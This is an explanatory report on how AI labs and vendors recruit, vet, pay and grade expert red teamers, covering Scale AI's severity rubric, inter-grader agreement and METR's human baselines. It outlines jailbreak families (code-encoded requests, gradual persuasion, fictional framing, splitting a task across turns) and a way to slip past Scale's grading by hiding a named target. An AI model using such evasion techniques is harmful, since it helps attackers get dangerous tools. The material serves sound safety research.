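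The researchers catalogued 35 techniques under 12 strategies, which Dolan (2025) groups into five families in *LLM red teamers*. Attackers might write a request in code, persuade the model in small steps, or place it in an imaginary world with different rules. They also retried the same prompt until it worked. None of these techniques requires a degree, although a good writer or a patient negotiator would have an advantage.

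Several of the interviewees became known through online communities. A few of the most active users built public collections of jailbreaks, and the companies whose models they had broken used those collections too. Competitions are another way to become known, and they give recruiters a result they can check. In HackAPrompt, a worldwide contest with ten levels of different restrictions, entrants usually had to make a model print a fixed sentence. Inie and colleagues wonder whether that fixed goal shaped how people attacked. A contestant who can make a model print a fixed sentence may be less skilled at getting a usable toxin recipe from it over forty messages, which is closer to the work that labs pay for.

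The interviewees were mostly early enthusiasts rather than hourly contractors for data vendors. The researchers chose them because they were prominent and well connected, and did not measure how often each person succeeded. The study is therefore good evidence that capable attackers come from many backgrounds, but weak evidence about which background produces the best attackers.

### Whether the filter finds good testers

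Getting a forbidden answer out of a model takes different skills from judging how dangerous the answer is. Nanna Inie told Dolan that traditional cybersecurity experts "had very little advantage" in attacking language models. She compared such attacks to social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving up secrets. Her paper cites an experiment by Yu and others in which 92 participants from different backgrounds tried to jailbreak models. People without special training could do it, though those who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking higher tended to succeed more often.

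If this still holds, a vendor that requires the OSCP for jailbreaking will turn away people who could do the job. It may hold less well now, because labs have put external filters around their models since those interviews, and some attacks on them may require more technical skill. The certificate makes much more sense for judging exploits. OpenAI accepts either depth in security or depth in model evaluation and automation in its advertisement for a cyber red teamer on its own staff.

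The evidence on automated interviews is better, but it comes from other kinds of work. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) summarises a trial by Jabarian and Henkel, who randomly assigned 67,056 eligible job applications. Their main comparison between AI and human interviewers covered 53,660 of them. Applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to get an offer, and 18% more likely to start the job and stay at least a month. Productivity did not differ meaningfully among the workers whose output the researchers could observe. The trial covered one provider, one labour market and one family of jobs.

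The result suggests that a machine can interview about as well as a recruiter in that setting. The finding doesn't help much with red teaming, where a contract may last three weeks and one-month retention is irrelevant.

*Better Together* (2025) reports two experiments in which employers chose finalists using either information from an AI interview or résumés. Finalists chosen with the AI-interview information passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often. The gain is large, but it shows only that one interview predicts another, not that either predicts job performance, let alone skill at attacking chatbots.

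Candidates can also cheat in automated interviews by having a chatbot suggest answers, and a chatbot can easily write a fluent account of penetration testing. Mercor told Mint that it requires only a small percentage of applicants to share their screens to show their work, and that it had caught some contractors using AI to do the work after they were hired. Companies that connect investors with specialists face a cruder version of the problem. Hoffman (2026) reports in *Demand for AI experts brings deepfakes and chatbot impostors* that these companies have begun to add identity checks and questions designed to trip up AI avatars.

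Some applicants regard the interview as arbitrary. bianet, a Turkish news site, quotes Reddit replies from people with doctorates and experience of AI work who had not won a contract and could see no pattern in who did. It also reports that the interviewers assess speech, including filler words, pace and enunciation. Mercor says it never evaluates personal characteristics such as age, gender or ethnicity. But if pace and enunciation affect the score, a strong virologist who speaks hesitant English could lose to a weaker one who speaks fluently, even if nobody intends it. The Reddit complaints come from unsuccessful applicants, so they can't show how common such errors are.

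bianet also cites Mercor's claim to accept only 1 to 2% of its talent pool. A.Team's *How to read acceptance rate claims* points out that such a rate depends on who applied. A.Team, which runs its own marketplace for freelancers, argues that a low rate among people who chose to apply is still a meaningful signal. That is too generous for a vendor that pays people to spread its listings, since every unsuitable applicant who follows a link pushes the rate down without improving anyone whom the company accepts.

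Mercor's acceptance rate is hard to interpret. Forbes' *S 22 godine osnovali startup i postali milijarderi*, the Croatian version of a 2026 investigation, puts the number of Mercor's experts at 50,000, which is 1% of the five million people its chief executive says are in the network. The match may be a coincidence, but a company could get such a figure by dividing its active contractors by its registered accounts, even if it had never turned most of those people down. It's also unclear what would count as acceptance in the standing pools, where Mercor neither accepts nor rejects anyone. A 1% rate also wouldn't show that the vetting identifies expertise, since a lottery could have the same rate.

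The paid trial is the most convincing part of the process, because a person watches the applicant do several hours of similar work. Mercor could do the same for red teaming by giving applicants an hour with an older model and a fixed list of requests it refuses. Experts could then grade the answers without seeing the applicants' credentials, and Mercor could compare those grades with interview scores, certificates and later performance on projects. Vendors already have most of the data for this comparison. Until one publishes it, their claims about selecting the best testers rest on plausible credentials and on interview research from other occupations.

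Vendors' own certificates deserve the least weight. Mercor's *Learn the skills that power the AI economy* describes free courses that take a few hours, require no experience and allow three attempts at each knowledge check. Mercor calls a certificate a "positive signal" for matching people to work. A certificate may be a reasonable sign of interest, but it can't distinguish skilled testers from people who passed through persistence.

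### What the checks leave out

Mercor says its screening companies may look for criminal records, fraud or malpractice suits, and names on terrorism or money-laundering watchlists. They also search for damaging press coverage and require seven years of addresses. For finance and legal roles, they may check sanctions lists and disciplinary records. A person who passes does not normally repeat the check for five years. Other vendors also have compulsory checks. According to iMerit's *Background Check*, anyone who refuses one will get no job and lose access to its platforms.

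It is less clear who confirms that a biologist has the doctorate listed on their résumé. In its guide to identity checks, Mercor says the background check covers employment and education history, but its description of the background check doesn't list either. Mercor otherwise says only that it verifies the backgrounds of people who join its pools.

Criminal record checks also reveal little about someone using another person's identity, because they examine that other person's record. Fortune (2026) reports that in April 2026 a US judge sentenced a New Jersey man to nine years in prison for helping to place North Korean IT workers at more than 100 American companies. His network had stolen the identities of more than 80 Americans and forged Social Security cards and driving licences.

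Mercor also seems to have had North Korean operatives on its projects. Five former employees told Forbes that suspicions went back to November 2024. One employee reviewing interview videos saw a candidate in a room full of people wearing identical headsets, and the same room appeared from a different angle in another candidate's video. Some of the suspected operatives reportedly worked on projects for American labs, including Anthropic, and colleagues rated them among the best programmers. One had become a project manager before Mercor's fraud detection confirmed the suspicion.

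A skills test may work perfectly and still let in a hostile person, who has every reason to be good at the job. Mercor has since set up an anti-fraud team and adopted Persona's identity checks, which make a stolen name harder to use. But these checks can't stop someone who uses their real identity from passing the work to another person or selling what they learn.

Staff can also bypass the vetting. According to several former employees, the manager of Mercor's Anthropic account hired his brother and father as "experts" and paid them hundreds of thousands of dollars in bonuses. Mercor said that it recovered the money and that clients lost nothing. The case concerned training data, but a manager could place relatives on a project that handles dangerous material in the same way.

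Motive is even harder to check. *Summon a demon and bind it* reports that its interviewees said they meant no harm, but acknowledges that people are unlikely to confess to crimes in an interview. Mercor can ask a virologist about responsible handling of dual-use information, but a person with bad intentions knows the expected answer. A criminal record check identifies only people who have already been caught.

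None of the listings described above requires a security clearance. Governments grant clearances for access to their own secrets, and a vendor can't simply order one for a commercial contract. The virology listing's rule on nationality and location doesn't replace a clearance, because it doesn't cover an individual's finances, associates or intentions. US law requires an FBI risk assessment of people who handle the most dangerous pathogens in a laboratory, but someone who spends weeks asking an unfiltered model about the same pathogens may face only the vendor's own checks.

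Conflicts of interest get similarly little attention. Mercor may withdraw a contract before onboarding because of a "duplicate or conflicting assignment", but that could mean only that two jobs have overlapping hours. Under the standard terms in its listings, the work won't involve another employer's confidential information. This protects that employer's secrets but doesn't reveal the contractor's conflicts of interest. A chemist could test one lab's model while writing training data for its rival through a different vendor. That might be harmless, but the lab should know before relying on the chemist's findings.

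A project involving pathogens or working exploits would need more vetting than this. A person at the vendor or the lab should interview each expert live, confirm the degree with the university and speak to someone who has supervised the expert's work. Experts should declare their other clients, employers and financial interests, and update the list for every project. New testers should start with less dangerous material and see more as they earn trust, since restricting access protects a lab even when it has misjudged someone's motives. The lab should also repeat the background check more often than every five years.

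Such vetting would be slow, and it would exclude some of the best jailbreakers, including self-taught ones with no references. A lab can avoid part of that loss by dividing the work. A jailbreaker could test ways around the safeguards on requests that the model refuses but that would do little harm if answered. A closely vetted biologist with no jailbreaking skill could then try the successful method on the dangerous questions and judge the answers, so the jailbreaker would never need to see a pathogen protocol.

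## From an expert's attempt to a safety finding

When a tester gets a chatbot to write part of an attack, someone still has to judge what the user was asking for, how far the answer would help a criminal, and how soon the lab should act. Vendors seldom publish their rules for these judgements, but Scale AI has. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how the company tests models for frontier labs, other businesses and public bodies.

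### One finding, from taxonomy to fix

Scale writes two documents before anyone attacks the model, a harm taxonomy and a set of scoring rules. The taxonomy lists eight kinds of attacker capability, from reconnaissance (gathering information about a target) to data theft, and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Scale also decides in advance what counts as a violation. This decision is both ethical and technical, because much legitimate programming resembles attack code.

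Suppose a tester asks the model for a scanner, a program that searches software or a network for weak points. Security teams use scanners to find and fix weaknesses, and intruders use them to find a way in. In one conversation the tester wants to check their own code, and in another they name a target, but the model writes the same working scanner both times.

Graders score the request before they read the answer. Scale calls this score the request posture. Otherwise, a dangerous answer could make an innocent prompt look malicious, or a harmless one could do the reverse. Graders also disregard cover stories, such as a claim to be a penetration tester or a fictional framing, and score what the user actually wants the model to do.

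Next they score the uplift based on what the user would still have to supply. Someone given an explanation of scanning must still write the program and find a target, but someone with a working scanner only has to point it at a target. Graders look at the whole conversation, since attackers often split a job into pieces that each look harmless. If three partial answers add up to a working tool, Scale treats the model as having provided it.

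The two scores together determine the severity. Scale's top level is P0, for critical findings, followed by P1 for high and P2 for medium. When the request is more harmful, a smaller amount of help counts as a failure. A model can fail on a defensive question by returning working attack code, but if the user has named a victim, describing a method is enough to fail. The scanner is therefore a P2 finding when the user wanted to check their own code and a P0 finding when the user named a target.

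The developer then needs a report that lets its staff repeat the failure. Besides the transcript and notes described earlier, the report should give the model version and both scores. If the developer disagrees with the severity, it can use the scores to see whether the disagreement is about the request or the answer.

A fix for the scanner should make the model refuse the user who named a target and still help the one checking their own code. To guard against a fix that makes the model refuse every request for a scanner, Scale writes one topic in four ways and checks that the model's caution rises with the risk. Refusing a legitimate request is also a failure, and it matters in practice because most people who ask an AI model for security help are developers, students and defenders. Scale Labs, the company's research site, describes a separate check that uses 2,390 real interactions from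 the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an authorised contest, to measure how often models refuse legitimate defensive work.

Developers can also change who gets access to a capability. OpenAI argues in *Strengthening cyber resilience* that neither restricting knowledge nor vetting users is enough alone, because attackers and defenders rely on the same techniques. It favours several layers of safeguards. For the scanner, the model could answer general questions for everyone and reserve some working tools for verified security staff.

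Scale's own example exposes a weakness in its method. A patient attacker can leave out the victim's name and claim to own the code. If the target runs open-source software, the attacker can even paste in the real code. The grader then sees a defensive request and records a medium (P2) finding, although the attacker gets the same program. Ignoring cover stories helps when the request itself contains a clue, but here nothing in the request reveals the attacker's intent. So a lab shouldn't treat a large number of P2 findings as minor without asking what an attacker could do with the tools.

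The uplift score also doesn't show how much a model adds to the tools an actor already has, which a lab needs to know. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends measuring this added risk. The evaluator would name the actor and the obstacle that the model removes, then measure the change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise. A model that writes an ordinary port scanner, a tool that finds where a network accepts connections, adds little because anyone can download one. A model that writes a scanner able to find weaknesses no public tool can find would add much more. Scale's question about what the user must still supply would not distinguish these cases, because in both the user only has to aim the scanner.

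In September 2026, Scale compared six models by running the same 1,849 human-written prompts against each. The worst performer, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, produced a violation on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%. Attackers can therefore turn to a more permissive model, and Scale argues from this that refusing basic questions protects nobody.

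These percentages come from a simpler test than the one the scanner went through. Each prompt was a single message, so the test could not catch an attacker who splits a job over several turns. An AI judge, not a security expert, decided whether each answer was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on, without anyone having to run the code. Scale advises developers to test a model as a coding agent, which writes and runs programs, and to have cyber experts judge whether the result is dangerous. The 44% is a good measure of how readily the model helps, but a weaker measure of how much harm its help could do.

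### How far graders agree

Two reviewers without shared rules can read the same conversation and disagree about whether it shows a problem. Even with rules they will sometimes disagree, and a lab can measure how often by having both review the same answers independently. The percentage of answers on which they agree overstates their reliability when most answers are harmless, because two reviewers who passed nearly everything unread would still agree nearly all the time.

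Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In an invented example, two graders judge 100 answers. They flag the same 20 as harmful and pass the same 60. The first alone flags 12, and the second alone flags 8. They agree on 80 answers, so observed agreement is 0.80.

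Chance agreement depends on how often each grader flags answers. The first flagged 32 answers and the second flagged 28. If they had flagged at those rates at random, both would have flagged 0.32 × 0.28 of the answers, or about 9%, and both would have passed 0.68 × 0.72, or about 49%. Chance agreement is the sum, about 0.58. Kappa is the agreement above chance, 0.22, divided by the most agreement above chance that was possible, 0.42, which gives about 0.52.

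Statisticians often call a kappa of this size moderate, but this much disagreement between graders has a large effect on a safety finding. The model's violation rate is 20% if the lab counts an answer as harmful only when both graders flag it, and 40% if one flag is enough. A lab that publishes either rate without its counting rule leaves out a choice that can double the result.

Kappa becomes harder to interpret when violations are rare, as they now are for the best models. Suppose that both graders flag 2 answers out of 100, each flags another 4 alone, and both pass the remaining 90. They agree on 92 answers, more than before, but chance agreement is about 0.89, so kappa falls to 0.29. Of the 10 answers that at least one grader flagged, they agree on only 2. A lab can reduce this problem by giving graders a sample with extra borderline cases, as long as it doesn't use that sample to estimate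 the model's violation rate.

The basic form of kappa also treats all disagreements as equal. With Scale's severity levels, a disagreement between P0 and P1 would count as much as one between P0 and no finding. Weighted kappa suits severity scores better because it gives partial credit when ratings are close.

High agreement between graders doesn't prove they are right. Two people with no security experience might both flag a frightening script that could never run. When experts disagree, a lab should have a third expert read both sets of reasons. The disagreement often shows that a rule is unclear, which the lab would miss if it only averaged the two scores.

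### How instructions change what testers find

Graders can judge only the conversations that testers bring them, and testers look for what their instructions describe. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* examines how much the wording matters. The researchers first reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. The instructions varied along 13 dimensions. Their length ranged from a single line to several hundred words, and the time allowed ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks.

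They then ran an experiment with AI models as the attackers. They took five sets of instructions that organisations such as Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for people, and had a model rewrite each for three kinds of harm: loss of human autonomy, physical harm and psychological harm. They also used three levels of detail in naming the harm, which produced 45 versions. An AI attacker wrote 100 prompts from each version and refined them against five open-weight models, for a total of 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 remained after technical failures. A second AI model scored each answer on a ten-point scale, and the researchers counted six or more as a success.

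| Feature of the instructions | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Name a broad area of harm | 18.3% |
| Name a narrower area | 16.1% |
| Name one specific harm | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| Include examples | 21.7% |
| Include no examples | 14.4% |
| Define the harm | 15.1% |
| Don't define the harm | 18.7% |

The averages combine different patterns for different harms. For autonomy and physical harm, attacks succeeded less often as the instructions became more specific, but for psychological harm the most specific instructions worked best. Against one heavily guarded model, 13.9% of attacks succeeded when the instructions named physical harm in general, but only about 5% did when they were more precise, probably because naming a grave danger made the model refuse.

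A typical change of harm area shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of 1.24, almost as much as a typical change of target model, which shifted them by a factor of 1.31. Most of the variation in success had other causes. The four features of the instructions in the table explained about 6% of it on one standard measure.

The results for narrowness are the most reliable because the researchers set it themselves. Examples and definitions came with the original five sets of instructions, so their apparent effects may partly come from other differences between those sets. The main patterns held when the researchers repeated the experiment with a frontier model as attacker and again with one as target.

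No people took part, so the results can't be used to predict how a virologist or a penetration tester would respond. The researchers suggest that a definition of harm may make the AI attacker's prompts trigger refusals. A paid expert might write subtler prompts from the same definition, or might stick so closely to it that they miss a danger outside it. An example could also limit the ideas an expert comes up with by giving them something to copy. The obvious next step is a trial with human testers, which the researchers say they hope to prompt.

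Their advice on reporting applies whatever such a trial shows. An exercise can't rule out harms that nobody told the testers to look for, so a lab should publish the testers' instructions along with the success rate, or at least describe them if the full text would help attackers. For example, Scale's taxonomy covers eight kinds of cyber capability, so a clean result against it is evidence about those eight.

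### The people who build the tests

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent account of how testers make these choices. The researchers searched public repositories for red-teaming datasets, collections of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, and found 107 people who qualified for the study. They invited 76 of them and interviewed the 22 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Twelve had created their own datasets and ten had reused existing ones.

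The interviewees were very different from the expert contractors whom vendors recruit. Fifteen were doctoral students, all 22 had a background in computer science, and only three worked in industry. The researchers also excluded datasets about security exploits and code generation. The study is therefore good evidence about the academic tests that many later researchers borrow, but it offers little evidence about how a vendor's security experts work.

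Twenty of the 22 saw red teaming as a search through a huge space of possible prompts for as many successful attacks as possible. The other two treated it as detecting inappropriate content. Nineteen tested only single messages. One who studied longer conversations explained that a model may refuse a dangerous question but answer it later, once the user has hidden its purpose over several turns. Scale addresses this problem by scoring the conversation as a whole.

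Interviewees who reused datasets usually inherited someone else's definition of harm. One found that a popular collection contained many rewordings of the same harmful act. Another deleted 100 copyright prompts from a benchmark because their labels didn't fit his understanding of the law. A third chose mostly prompts about illegal acts because he considered fake news about celebrities less severe. Researchers who later download such a dataset may never learn that one student's ranking of harms shaped it.

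The interviewees also struggled to tell an apparent harm from a real one. A model may answer a request for a weapon with invented instructions that could not work, or it may refuse at first and then comply. One interviewee said that judging instructions for a poison gas requires professionals who can check their accuracy, yet none of the 22 had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming. Eight used human evaluation, mostly with students, colleagues or crowdworkers, and most had no stated criteria for choosing evaluators. Hiring chemists to judge chemistry answers would fill an obvious gap. It is harder to establish whether labs already do this consistently, because their projects are confidential and 13 of the 16 industry practitioners the researchers invited did not take part.

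### Choosing people for a human baseline

Severity scores describe individual answers. To judge how capable a model is overall, evaluators often compare it with skilled people, and the result depends heavily on whom they recruit. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, has published one of the most detailed methods for making these comparisons.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) describes how METR used professionals with experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They worked in the same computer environment as the AI agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio so that reviewers could check for cheating. METR paid bonuses for completing a task and for finishing faster than other participants. Of about 460 attempts, it kept 286 successful ones after removing failures, attempts on tasks it wasn't using, and attempts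 with problems such as the use of banned AI tools.

METR then combined the successful times for each task by taking their geometric mean, which reduces the influence of one very slow person. For two people who need one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reports that there were usually about four attempts per task. If nobody succeeded, METR estimated the time by hand. It then related these human times to each model's success rate and found the task length at which the model succeeded half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon.

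METR updated its results in November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update added tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite. It is difficult to have people attempt such long tasks. An earlier version of METR's suite had 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts only five with measured human times. Four attempts at each of the other 26 would take at least 832 hours. At $95 an hour, the average Mercor gives for its skilled professionals, that would cost about $80,000 before bonuses and the vendor's margin. That is a modest sum for a frontier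 lab, but finding qualified people who can spare several uninterrupted days may be harder.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how far METR's results depend on its human data. Counting the failed attempts raises the models' time horizons by 28 to 47%. When three out of four people fail a task, for example, the successful person's time understates how long most people would need. An error in the human data as large as the typical difference between individuals shifts the horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a ten-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours. The doubling time of the horizons is much steadier, changing by less than 10% in every variation the author tried.

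METR may also have given harder tasks to stronger people. If so, they would have finished faster, making the long tasks look shorter than they are, and the chart would understate the models' recent growth. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin makes a harsher criticism, that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of its own peers. The criticism is fair for any exact number of hours but less damaging to the trend, because METR compares successive models against largely the same people. Other researchers also recruit people they can easily reach. *Think Fast* (2026), which estimates how long a task models can do without writing out their reasoning, recruited people through its researchers' professional networks and collected 733 attempts, 495 of them successful. The researchers had 31 participation records but could not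 tell how many people these represented, so a few participants may have supplied many of the times.

The choice of experts for a safety test can determine when a lab takes precautions. OpenAI's threshold on TroubleshootingBench was the 80th percentile score of twelve scientists, so it lay near the third-best score. Replacing two or three strong scientists with weaker ones could have lowered it noticeably. A stronger group raises the threshold, so the model crosses it later. A lab that wants to delay costly safeguards therefore has a reason to recruit the best experts, while one that wants to advertise its model's ability benefits from a weaker group. There is no evidence that OpenAI chose its scientists for either reason. A lab could remove the temptation by fixing the recruitment criteria before it sees the model's score and by publishing the spread of human results.

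The right comparison group also depends on the threat. A lab that wants to know whether a model can replace an expert should compare it with specialists in exactly that field. If the question is whether the model helps a beginner, the lab needs an uplift trial with beginners, and a score from senior virologists is of very little use.

### What machines do and what experts still do

Automated attackers now do most of the work that requires many attempts. They can try thousands of wordings, then keep and revise the ones that come closest to success, as the attacker in the instructions experiment did.

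AI graders took over for the same reason. One person interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues had helped run a competition that produced more than two million chats, far too many for people to read. An AI grader receives an answer and a rubric and returns a score. Cheaper systems only search for harmful words, and they often flag harmless answers and miss harmful ones. Interviewees complained that AI graders gave different scores to the same prompt and that the good ones were expensive. One interviewee's laboratory lost access to OpenAI's models during a red-teaming study because the study involved generating harmful material.

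When real violations are rare, even an AI grader with a low error rate can flag more harmless answers than harmful ones. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, of which 100 are harmful. The grader catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 2% of the 9,900 harmless answers, or 198. It has then flagged 288 answers, and fewer than a third of them are harmful. A lab that reported the raw count would put the violation rate at 2.9% instead of 1%. An expert who reads the 288 flagged answers can remove the false alarms, but won't see any of the 10 harmful answers that the grader missed unless the lab also gives them a random sample of the rest.

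Before a lab relies on an AI grader, it should have two experts grade the same sample, then calculate the kappa between the experts and between the AI grader and each expert. If the three values are similar, the AI grader agrees with the experts about as well as they agree with each other, and it can reasonably do most of the grading. The lab has to repeat the check for each subject, because a grader that works well on hate speech may work poorly on pathogens.

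Experts still write the taxonomy and rubrics, judge whether a coding agent has built something dangerous, and settle cases where other graders disagree. METR's latest results support this division of work. Newsroom America reports that METR's researchers scored new AI evaluations designed by models and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

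Neither task involved malware or biology. The boundary will probably move as models improve. Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that the weak results on open-ended tasks did not surprise him, but that much more work is needed to understand them.

The boundary between human and automated grading has already moved for general raters. Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* quotes a WIRED report about GlobalLogic, which supplied raters to Google. Internal documents suggested that GlobalLogic was using the raters' work to train a system that would score answers automatically and replace the raters. Expert contractors also help automate their own work when they grade examples that a lab uses to train or check an AI grader. Their advantage is that the next generation of models will produce new kinds of answers, and someone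 will have to grade the first of those.

### When the human grader is a chatbot

Comparing people with AI is pointless if the people are secretly using AI. In September 2026, Cox reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their work for using AI. Cox read internal documents and spoke to three contractors on these projects, two of whom worked for Mercor. Two of the three said that colleagues had been dismissed or removed for using AI. One contractor admitted using it and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

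These contractors read and rated ChatGPT's answers, and Cox does not describe them as red teamers. Some projects had more than ten thousand contractors, according to one of the documents. The number dismissed is unknown, so the report can't show how common the practice is among expert contractors. Mercor said its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

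The documents told reviewers, who check other contractors' work, not to use AI detectors because they are unreliable. Reviewers could not use any AI tools, even Grammarly or a translation tool. They looked for signs such as repeated words, certain punctuation habits and very fast work, and had to judge the overall pattern. The documents also forbade them to tell a contractor why they suspected AI use, since that would make it easier to hide AI use.

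The ban on detectors is sensible, but the secrecy makes mistakes hard to correct. An expert who writes formulaic English or works fast because the question is easy could show several of the signs. If nobody tells them what looked suspicious, they can't offer their notes or explain their reasoning. Vendors could ask a suspected contractor to explain a few of their judgements in a live call, without revealing what prompted it. A security engineer who really analysed an exploit should be able to explain why it would fail.

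Hidden AI use makes agreement scores especially misleading. If two graders paste the same answers into the same chatbot, their kappa will be high even though no human has judged the answers. The lab may conclude that its rules are clear and its graders skilled. It may also use their grades to check an AI grader, and so compare one chatbot with another.

Kappa is better at exposing careless work than hidden chatbot use. A fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Random grading produces a kappa near zero with other graders, and consistently choosing the worst answer can push it below zero. Vendors can catch both problems by mixing in answers that trusted experts have already graded. To catch chatbot use, some of these must be answers that chatbots are known to misjudge, such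 as a convincing exploit that fails when someone runs it.

METR's recordings are more direct evidence because a reviewer can watch how a participant reached an answer instead of guessing from the prose. A vendor using this method would have to record its contractors' screens for hours at a time.

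## Pay, contracts and monitoring

Some vendors use software that records contractors' screens, both to catch cheating and to decide how many hours to pay for. An expert's earnings therefore depend on what the vendor counts as working time as well as on the advertised rate.

### Advertised rates

Vendors pay for most safety testing by the hour. Mercor tells applicants in its general listing for AI red-teamers that the rate varies with the project, customer and type of content. One hourly job is Mercor's *CVE Vulnerability Expert*, in which contractors check whether a practice system faithfully reproduces a known software flaw and whether the proposed repair works. Another is micro1's *Biosecurity & Synthetic Biology Expert*, in which specialists draw up a taxonomy of biological misuse and set severity ratings. Mercor instead pays a fixed sum per completed task for its *Penetration Tester*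 job, which includes writing realistic security scenarios and reviewing a model's threat analysis.

The table adds four other openings that Mercor advertised in 2026.

| Work | Vendor | Advertised pay |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration-testing tasks | Mercor | $1,750–2,150 per task |
| General AI red teaming | Mercor | $50–111 an hour |
| Investigating security alerts | Mercor | $70–95 an hour |
| Vulnerability review | Mercor | $70–90 an hour |
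| AI safety red teaming | Mercor | $70–84 an hour |
| Security engineering for AI safety | Mercor | $60–90 an hour |
| Biosecurity evaluation | micro1 | $50–90 an hour |
| AI safety work in English and Punjabi | Mercor | $20–22 an hour |

Mercor pays its skilled professionals an average of $95 an hour, and only the general red-teaming range goes above that, so testing models for danger doesn't seem to pay better than other expert work. Some other professions can earn far more. Listings for civil rights attorneys advertise up to $400 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026).

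The Punjabi job pays less than a third of the rate for AI safety red teaming, although Mercor calls the people it wants "AI safety experts". Their work may be simpler. But someone who finds that a model refuses a dangerous request in English and answers it in Punjabi has found a serious weakness, and Mercor pays that person about as much as a general rater.

Salaried specialists usually earn less per hour on paper than contractors. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put median pay in May 2024 at about $125,000 a year, or $60 an hour, for information security analysts, and a little under $90,000, or about $42 an hour, for microbiologists. But American employers also pay for insurance, leave and payroll taxes, which make up roughly 30% of what an employee costs them. With these included, the hourly figures rise to about $86 for security analysts and $60 for microbiologists.

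So a vulnerability reviewer on $80 an hour, who has to buy insurance and take holidays unpaid, does slightly worse than a typical salaried analyst. A biosecurity contractor on $70 does somewhat better than a typical microbiologist, though micro1 prefers people with at least five years' experience, and they would probably earn more than the median in a salaried job too. Red teamers employed by a frontier lab do better than either contractor. The OpenAI salary of $198,000 to $320,000 mentioned earlier comes to between $95 and $154 an hour for a full working year, before equity. Contractors are better off if they test models in the evening and already get insurance through a day job.

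### What an hour is worth

A fixed price per task puts the risk of slow work on the expert. At $1,950, the middle of Mercor's penetration-testing range, a contractor must finish in under 22 hours to earn $90 an hour, the top rate for vulnerability review. The rate falls to $65 at 30 hours and about $49 at 40 hours. Mercor's listing gives no expected duration, so applicants can't tell which rate to expect. Mercor does offer weekly bonuses to top performers and a possible move to hourly pay for people who keep up their quality.

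Hourly contracts can also pay less than they seem to, because some of the work may be unpaid:

effective rate = (paid hours × hourly rate) / (paid hours + unpaid hours)

Suppose a contractor is paid $80 an hour for 20 hours, but also spends six unpaid hours reading instructions, waiting for tasks and finishing work that ran over its time limit. The effective rate is then about $62 an hour. Some unpaid time comes before the job starts. For one cybersecurity project, Mercor promised to pay for up to an hour of onboarding, including the screening, but only to the people it hired.

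The best figures on unpaid waiting come from lower-paid work. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and interviews with 15. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% were paid for time when no tasks were available. The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Eight additional unpaid hours a week would reduce the effective wage to about $11.75 an hour.

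In a survey of data workers, including people who rate Google's search results, a quarter of respondents relied on public assistance and 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities. The published headline figures don't separate out safety specialists, so they are a poor guide to what a penetration tester earns. They are more useful as a warning about unpaid time, since expert contractors often get their tasks through the same kind of queue.

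### Projects that stop without notice

Under its standard terms, Mercor hires experts as independent contractors, pays them weekly, and may extend, shorten or end a project early "depending on needs and performance". Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next*, a March 2026 investigation in The Verge and New York Magazine, shows how this can work in practice. Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people who produce AI training data, including lawyers, screenwriters, designers and scientists, but describes none of them as a safety or security specialist. Vendors may treat penetration testers better, if only because they are harder to replace.

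Dzieza interviewed Katya, the former journalist who moved from writing rubrics to general rating. She had been counting on the money from her first project for an apartment deposit when her supervisors cancelled it. A later project resembled the one she had enjoyed, but it paid $8 an hour less and also required her to find requests that made the model fail, with no extra time. Nearly every worker Dzieza interviewed described the same pattern of growing demands, shorter time limits and falling pay.

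In November 2025, Mercor ended a project tagging Instagram videos for Meta, which was general data work and employed about 5,000 people. It then invited the workers to do the same job under a new name for $16 an hour instead of $21. The new rate was below the minimum wage in California and some other states. A supervisor wrote that Mercor would not actively recruit in those states but that people already on the project could stay at the new rate.

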